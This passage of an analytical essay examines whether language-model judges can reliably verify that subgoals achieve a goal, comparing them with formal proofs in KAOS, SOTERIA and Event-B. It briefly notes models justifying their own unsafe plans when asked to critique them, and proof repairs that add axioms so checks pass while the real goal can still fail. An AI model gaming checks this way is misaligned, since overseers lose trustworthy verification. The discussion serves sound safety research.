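If the judge in the table accepts half of a new planner's refinements, about 48% of them are sound. The denominator is Youden's index, written as a number up to 1. When it is close to 0, the judge accepts about the same share of refinements from good and bad planners, so *A* gives almost no information about *p*. The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the planner changes.

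### One unsound refinement in a goal tree

A planner usually refines its subgoals repeatedly, producing a tree of refinements. If any refinement in the tree is unsound, achieving every subgoal at the bottom no longer guarantees the goal at the top.

Suppose a tree has 40 refinements, each with a 20% chance of being unsound, and the judge accepts 5% of unsound refinements. The chance that a given refinement is unsound and gets past the judge is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. The chance that this happens at least once in the tree is

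1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If the judge accepts 0.5% of unsound refinements, the chance falls to about 4%. At GPT-4's rate of 18.6% on Blocksworld plans, the chance is 78%.

To keep the risk below 1%, the judge could accept no more than about one in 800 unsound refinements. To be 95% confident that its error rate was this low, we would have to test it on about 2,400 unsound refinements and see it reject them all. GPT-4's Blocksworld test contained only 345 invalid plans.

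These calculations assume that each refinement is unsound, and each verdict wrong, independently of the others. In practice, a judge that doesn't take heat into account may accept every refinement that leaves it out. At the extreme, a judge would accept either all the unsound refinements in a tree or none. With a 5% false acceptance rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be no more than 5%, but a tree with any false acceptances would have about eight. The average number of false acceptances per tree is 0.4 whether or not the errors are independent.

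The calculations also apply the same false acceptance rate to every unsound refinement, although a planner's own mistakes may be harder to detect than the average fault in a test.

### What false rejections cost

False rejections add up, even though the planner can try again after each one. In a tree with 32 sound refinements, a judge with GPT-4o's false rejection rate on plans would reject about ten of them. If the planner has already refined the subgoals, a false rejection near the top of the tree can also discard everything below it.

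False rejections can also make the finished tree worse. Suppose the planner keeps replacing a rejected refinement until the judge accepts one, and each new proposal again has an 80% chance of being sound. The judge still accepts 5% of unsound refinements.

| | No false rejections | 30% of sound refinements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals needed for 40 refinements | 49 | 70 |
| Accepted refinements that are sound | 98.8% | 98.2% |
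| Chance of an unsound refinement in the tree | 39% | 51% |

Even if the judge never rejects a sound refinement, the risk is higher than the earlier 33%, because the replacement for a rejected unsound refinement may also be unsound and get accepted. False rejections raise the risk further, because the planner then replaces sound refinements too, and some of the replacements are unsound and get accepted. So a stricter judge makes the tree safer only if it reduces the acceptance rate of unsound refinements by a larger factor than that of sound ones.

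### Judges that accept too much

Jain and colleagues tested whether judges are biased towards accepting what they judge. Fourteen models wrote comments to help school students find the mistakes in 366 programs the students had written, and then judged one another's comments. People labelled all the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

Most judges wrongly rejected less than 4% of the valid comments but wrongly accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones, a pattern the researchers call agreeableness. A judge with error rates of 4% and 75% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted every comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the fewest invalid comments, 46.5%, but also rejected the most valid ones, 16.2%.

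How agreeable a model is seems to depend on what it is judging. GPT-4o was one of the 14 judges, so it rejected at most 16.2% of the valid comments, but it rejected far more of the valid plans and correct programs in the other studies. Like the comments, goals in ordinary language allow many good answers and come with no complete set of rules, so a planner's designer should expect a lenient judge until a test on similar goals shows otherwise.

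### Why more judges may not help

One remedy is to accept a refinement only if two models approve it. If each model accepts 5% of unsound refinements and their mistakes are independent, the pair accepts only 0.25%, and the risk for the tree of 40 falls from 33% to 2%. If the second model accepts half of the unsound refinements that the first accepts, the pair accepts 2.5%, and the risk is still 18%. The pair also rejects more sound refinements than either model alone, unless one model's false rejections include all of the other's.

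Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models and usually with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

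Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to get independent verdicts by combining the best available models. Some of the shared errors may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people as well as models.

These percentages don't measure how often a second judge would repeat a false acceptance. Two judges that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree, so the useful figure is how often both are wrong about the same refinement. To find that rate, researchers would have to give several judges the same unsound refinements and count the false acceptances they share.

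The voting results from Jain and colleagues give some indirect evidence that judges make the same errors. A majority vote of the 14 judges accepted 80.8% of the invalid comments. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges objected to reduced this to 69.1%, but it also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments. If each judge had independently rejected 4% of the valid comments, only about 0.2% of those comments would have received four or more objections. The judges differed in strictness, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 0.2% and 4.5%, so they probably often objected to the same valid comments.

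Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. Santos and colleagues took the majority of ten answers from GPT-4, which raised its accuracy on consent rules by only 0.3 points, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes across tries. Voting helped Gemini more in Blocksworld, so the benefit depends on the task.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which side another model had taken in 300 conversations. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations. When two judges disagree on a case that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show how often all four models made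 the same mistake.

### Judges that favour their own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *UDA* (2025) measured it by comparing the scores models gave their own answers with the scores other judges gave them. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of open-ended questions, so some models scored their own answers lower than the other judges did.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier findings that models prefer their own text more strongly when they are better at recognizing it, and that this preference grows when a model repeatedly revises its own answers. A planner that revises its refinements until it approves of them does much the same thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents' plans, warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when asked to critique it.

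A model may score its own work highly because the work is better, not because the model is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate these explanations by using tasks whose answers a program can check. The same approach would work for goal refinement. Two models would each write refinements, and both would judge all the unsound ones. If each model accepted its own unsound refinements more often than the other model accepted them, that would be evidence of self-preference.

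Even a judge without self-preference could miss its own omissions. If a model's plan for delivering vaccines doesn't include keeping them cold because the model overlooked heat, it may overlook heat again when it judges the plan. Using another model as the judge would help only if that model took heat into account.

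## Whether a model's verdict can replace a formal proof

A formal proof partly protects against omissions that a planner and its judge share, because every line must follow from the stated premises. If no premise connects the journey with the vaccine's condition, nobody can derive that usable vaccine arrives, however obvious that seems.

### How engineers prove a refinement in KAOS

KAOS lets engineers write goals in temporal logic and prove that a set of subgoals achieves its parent. The formal notation is optional. Van Lamsweerde compares it to a second button, which engineers press only for critical parts of a system. A few symbols are enough to follow the proofs:

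- ◇P means that P is true now or at some later time, and ◇≤T P means that this happens within time T
- □≤T P means that P is true from now until time T has passed
- ○P means that P is true at the next moment
- P ⇒ Q means that at every moment, if P is true, then so is Q.

A ⇒ ◇B therefore means that whenever A is true, B is true then or later. In short, A leads to B.

Proving each refinement with a general theorem prover takes an expert, and a failed attempt gives little indication of what is missing. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) instead proposed a catalogue of common refinements. Each pattern is proved once, and engineers then reuse the proof by filling in their own goals.

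One of the most common patterns introduces a milestone M between A and B:

A ⇒ ◇M, M ⇒ ◇B ⊢ A ⇒ ◇B

To derive it, take any moment at which A is true. Because A leads to M, M is true then or later. "M leads to B" applies at every moment, including the one when M is true, so B is true at that moment or later. Since this holds for every moment at which A is true, A leads to B. The argument would fail if "M leads to B" held only at the start, because M might come true later without B ever following. If A leads to M within *s* days and M leads to B within *t* days, A leads to B within *s* + *t* days.

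Another pattern splits a goal by case, and it has a part that is easy to forget. Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, applies it to the train that has to move on to the next block. The two subgoals about the signal match two parts of the pattern, but it needs a third:

A ⇒ A W B

W means "unless", so A has to stay true unless B comes true. In the example, the train has to stay in its block until it reaches the next one. An engineer who matches the two subgoals to the pattern sees at once which one is missing. The general proof takes eleven lines, and engineers don't have to repeat it for trains.

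### The vaccine delivery as a proof

To formalize the vaccine example, let Wed be true at the start of Wednesday, and let Sent be true when the batch leaves the depot. AtClinic, Cold and Usable describe the batch itself. Time is in days, so "by Friday" means within three days of the start of Wednesday. The goal is

Wed ⇒ ◇≤3 (AtClinic ∧ Usable)

The three original subgoals become

- Wed ⇒ ◇≤1 Sent
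- Sent ⇒ ◇≤2 AtClinic
- AtClinic ⇒ ◇ Received.

The milestone pattern combines the first two subgoals into Wed ⇒ ◇≤3 AtClinic. The proof can't go further because no premise contains Usable. The goal can't be proved another way either, because the vaccine can spoil on the truck while all three subgoals are true.

Adding the subgoal that the batch stays cold is still not enough to prove the goal, because there is no premise about what cold does for a vaccine. The goal can be proved once the domain assumptions are added as well.

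| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wed ⇒ ◇≤1 Sent | subgoal |
| 2 | Sent ⇒ ◇≤2 AtClinic | subgoal |
| 3 | Wed ⇒ ◇≤3 AtClinic | lines 1 and 2, milestone pattern |
| 4 | Wed ⇒ □≤3 Cold | subgoal |
| 5 | Wed ⇒ Usable | domain assumption |
| 6 | Usable ∧ Cold ⇒ ○Usable | domain assumption |
| 7 | Wed ⇒ □≤3 Usable | lines 4, 5 and 6, moment by moment |
| 8 | Wed ⇒ ◇≤3 (AtClinic ∧ Usable) | lines 3 and 7 |

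Line 7 uses induction over time. The batch is usable at the start, and because it is cold at every moment of the three days, it stays usable from each moment to the next. It is therefore usable throughout the three days, including when it reaches the clinic.

Without line 5, the batch could have expired before Wednesday, and without line 6, it could spoil in the cold. The proof never uses receipt by the nurse, which confirms that this subgoal is unnecessary. Dispatch is now necessary, because line 2 applies only to a batch that has left the depot.

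### What the proof leaves unchecked

A formal proof guarantees that the goal is achieved in every possible course of events where the subgoals and assumptions are true. Proofs also combine, so if engineers prove all 40 refinements in a tree, the subgoals at the bottom guarantee the goal at the top, whereas a model's errors add up over the 40 verdicts. But the guarantee covers only the formulas, and it can still fail people in three ways.

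The formulas given to a solver may not express what the user meant. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for a day when three people can meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first translation stated when each person was free but not when they were busy. A solver could therefore have treated everyone as free on Wednesday and proposed that day, which would have satisfied the formulas even though David and Alex are busy then.

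Errors like this may be common. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. That range comes from a single benchmark, and newer models probably do better.

The domain assumptions may be false. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, start with the goal that an autopilot enables reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway:

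MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled

The autopilot cannot sense whether the plane is moving on the runway, so a pattern from their catalogue replaces this with something closer to what sensors can detect:

- WheelsTurning ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled
- MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning.

The two lines entail the goal, and the pattern comes with a proof. But the second line is the false assumption that may have caused the Airbus accident at Warsaw. The formal method itself suggested this assumption, because the refinement needed some link between the wheels and the runway.

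The goal may also be wrong, and a proof that the subgoals achieve it would not reveal this. If the clinic vaccinates children on Thursday, a delivery on Friday achieves the goal but comes too late for them. Engineers look for such mistakes by asking why each goal matters, and the answer may be a higher goal that needs different subgoals.

A language model can help here because it has general knowledge, such as the fact that freezing ruins some vaccines. If the batch freezes against an ice pack, it is cold the whole time but no longer usable, so line 6 is false. A proof checker would still accept the proof, but a language model could flag the plan's unstated assumption that this vaccine tolerates freezing.

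The same general knowledge can do harm by hiding a missing assumption. If an engineer leaves out line 6, the proof fails and the engineer has to ask what keeps the vaccine usable. A judge might fill in "cold vaccine stays usable" without saying so, much as GPT-4o seems to have filled gaps in the evidence about school science. Nobody then checks whether the assumption is true of this vaccine.

### The case for relying on the verdict

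Most planners have no formal model of their domain, so a designer might want to rely on a judge alone. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. In tests, the judge rarely accepts insufficient refinements.
2. The tests resemble the refinements that it will judge in use.
3. Its mistakes are independent of the planner's.
4. People can audit its reasons.

If all four are true, an acceptance is strong evidence that the subgoals are enough, and a proof may not be worth the trouble.

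On short plans with complete rules, GPT-5 accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans it judged directly, and translating them for NuSMV did not reduce that rate. But nobody has measured a rate this low on goals in ordinary language. Defenders of the language model can argue that it is unfair to demand perfection from it alone, because formal methods also fail when a translation is bad or an assumption is false. That is a good reply to anyone who takes "formally verified" to mean "certain to work". It is weaker against a formal model that people have checked carefully, because they can correct a wrong formula once and reuse it, while a language model can make a new mistake on every refinement it judges.

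In mathematics, programs can check formal proofs line by line, but proofs in ordinary language need a reader. When Huang, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, rejecting a proof on any single objection raised Youden's index, measured against expert grades, from about 60 to 70. A model can be useful as a second check on a proof and still pass one faulty proof in six, even though mathematics has an unusually clear standard for what counts as sufficient.

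The assumption that test cases resemble those met in use is harder to defend. Researchers often make faulty cases by altering good ones, but Mahmud's judges missed three times as many faults when a model had made them by itself. A designer could have people label several hundred of the planner's own refinements. To show with 95% confidence that the judge accepts fewer than 0.5% of the insufficient ones, it would have to reject about 600 of them without a mistake. This is a lot of work, but possible for a planner that handles similar requests every day. The result would no longer hold if the planner, the judge or the kind of request changed.

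Researchers could use KAOS patterns to build tests with less effort. They could fill in a pattern with everyday goals, delete one subgoal, and know for certain that the rest are insufficient. Deleting "the train stays in its block" would leave a much subtler gap than deleting the train's departure. But every case would have the pattern's structure, which a planner's omissions may not have.

Independence is the weakest of the four premises because models share so many mistakes. A proof checker has an advantage here, since it shares no background knowledge with the planner. That advantage shrinks if the planner also writes the formulas, because it may omit heat from the domain assumptions or assume that all delivered vaccine is usable.

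An audit works better for rejections than for acceptances. If a judge rejects a set of subgoals because a vaccine might get warm, a person can check whether the objection is sound. To accept a set, the judge has to rule out every way the goal could fail, and an explanation of why the plan looks complete doesn't show which ways the judge considered. GPT-4's critiques were also often wrong even when its verdicts were right. The explanations in Farrag's study were nearly all correct, but they explained rejections.

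A designer can make an acceptance easier to audit by requiring the judge to list every fact it relied on beyond the subgoals. Someone who knows vaccines could then question an assumption such as "cold vaccine stays usable". But the list might be incomplete, and only a proof would show that nothing is missing.

The argument for replacing a formal proof with a model's verdict is strongest for short plans with written rules, particularly where mistakes are easy to undo. The evidence does not yet support any of the argument's premises well enough for a large goal tree in ordinary language.

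### Leaving correctness to verifiers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues rejected using a model's verdict in place of a formal proof. In their framework, a language model proposes plans and a group of critics checks them. Sound verifiers, such as VAL, check correctness, while language models may judge style and fit with the user's preferences, where there may be no exact standard. Language models can also help people write the formal models that the verifiers use.

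Joint sufficiency is a question of correctness, so under this division a language model should not decide it. This advice is sensible for Blocksworld, because VAL is fast and sound. But most real goals have no such verifier. For example, none can determine whether three sentences about a delivery guarantee usable vaccine, and refusing to use a language model would leave that question unanswered.

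Supporters of LLM-Modulo can answer that people should build a verifier where mistakes are serious. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOTERIA* for agents that handle tasks such as cancelling flights. A language model drafted formal rules from a company's written policy and from descriptions of the agent's tools. The researchers then went through the policy clause by clause, corrected the rules and added missing ones. They can reuse the rules for every task in the same field.

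For each task, a language model writes a plan, and a verification program called Dafny checks three properties before the agent acts:

- every tool call meets the tool's preconditions
- the plan never gets stuck halfway
- every possible run of the plan follows the policy.

In one example, the request is to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects the plan because the policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. The request doesn't mention flights already taken, so a detector that compared the plan with the request would probably have missed the omission.

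The plans can contain smaller plans. The verifier treats each smaller plan as a contract, using only what that plan requires at the start and guarantees at the end. This keeps the proof of the larger plan manageable, and it follows the same logic as a proof that subgoals achieve their parent goal.

He and colleagues also check some domain assumptions while the agent works. A proof about a plan assumes that each tool does what its contract specifies. If a tool returns something else, the system stops, because the proof no longer applies. A similar rule for the vaccine would stop the delivery if a thermometer showed the box was cold but a test showed the vaccine had spoiled.

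Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents followed the formal rules 100% of the time, compared with at most 93% for other methods. Part of this result comes from a monitor that blocks forbidden calls during the work. The system needs the monitor because some plans pass only part of the verification and agents don't always follow their plans. The 100% covers only rules that somebody formalized, so an agent could break any other rule without lowering the score. None of the three checks proves that the plan does everything the user asked for.

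Blocking unsafe actions can also keep agents from completing their tasks. In another experiment described in the survey of safe agents, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. He and colleagues report task success 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with other methods, which they attribute to the verified plan showing the agent another way to proceed.

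### When a model writes the formulas and repairs the proof

*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more of the formal work. Event-B is a notation for describing systems by their variables, the events that change them, and the properties that must always hold. Engineers start with a simple model and add detail in steps. At each step, a program generates proof obligations, which are formulas that must be proved to show that the model is consistent and that the new details preserve what was true before. This differs from goal refinement, but *An Event-B formalization of KAOS goal refinement patterns* shows how to build Event-B models from KAOS goals, following the same refinement patterns.

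In Wang and colleagues' system, GPT-5 receives requirements in ordinary language, divides them among the steps and writes the models. A model checker looks for counterexamples, and theorem provers try the proof obligations. When a proof fails, GPT-5 chooses a repair to the proof, the model or both. The researchers tested the system on 27 descriptions of algorithms and real systems, with an average of 182 proof obligations each. The table gives percentages by number of requirements.

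| | 3–8 requirements | 9–13 | 14–24 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof obligations proved in the final model | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Obligations linking one step to the next proved | 100 | 95.6 | 82.1 | 92.6 |
| Requirements fulfilled | 94.2 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Requirements fulfilled by GPT-5 with provers but no repairs | 75.5 | 70.9 | 60.5 | 69.0 |

The repairs and the gradual refinement clearly helped, and the whole process took an average of 74 minutes per system. But GPT-5 labels which part of the model represents each requirement, and a requirement counts as fulfilled if that part is free of errors and the related proofs succeed. A requirement could therefore count as fulfilled even if its formula means something slightly different. The score also assumes that a requirement fulfilled in an early model stays fulfilled in later ones. For the largest systems, 18% of the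 obligations needed to justify this assumption were unproved, so 93.7% may be too high.

A proof can also succeed when the formal model contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a model that an earlier system, PAT-Agent, produced for an algorithm that finds the smallest value of a function. The model passed the model checker, but it could finish only if the smallest value was 3.

More than half of the successful repairs changed the model, either alone or together with the proof. Many such changes are reasonable. In one example, GPT-5 added the condition that a counter is at least 1, which was true because the counter starts at 1 and only grows. But some repairs add an axiom, a statement that later proofs may use without proving it. If the vaccine proof stopped at line 3, a repair could complete it without any cold storage by adding the axiom "vaccine that arrives is usable" or a new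 condition that vaccine can arrive only if it is usable. The provers would correctly accept either proof, even though the vaccine could still spoil in the sun.

A person should therefore review every repair that adds an assumption or rules out an event in the outside world. The provers can show that the conclusion follows from an axiom, and the model checker can test the axioms for contradictions, but an axiom can be false even if it is consistent with the others.

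*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) focuses on translating natural language into logic. Language models first translate a written policy, with optional help from people. To check a statement against the policy, the system translates the statement several times and tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. The paper reports soundness above 99%, with almost no false acceptances.

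Comparing translations is a good way to catch random slips, because two translations are unlikely to contain exactly the same one. It works less well when the model misunderstands the sentence in the same way each time. If every translation of "by Friday" means "before Friday", the translations will be equivalent and the comparison will miss the error.
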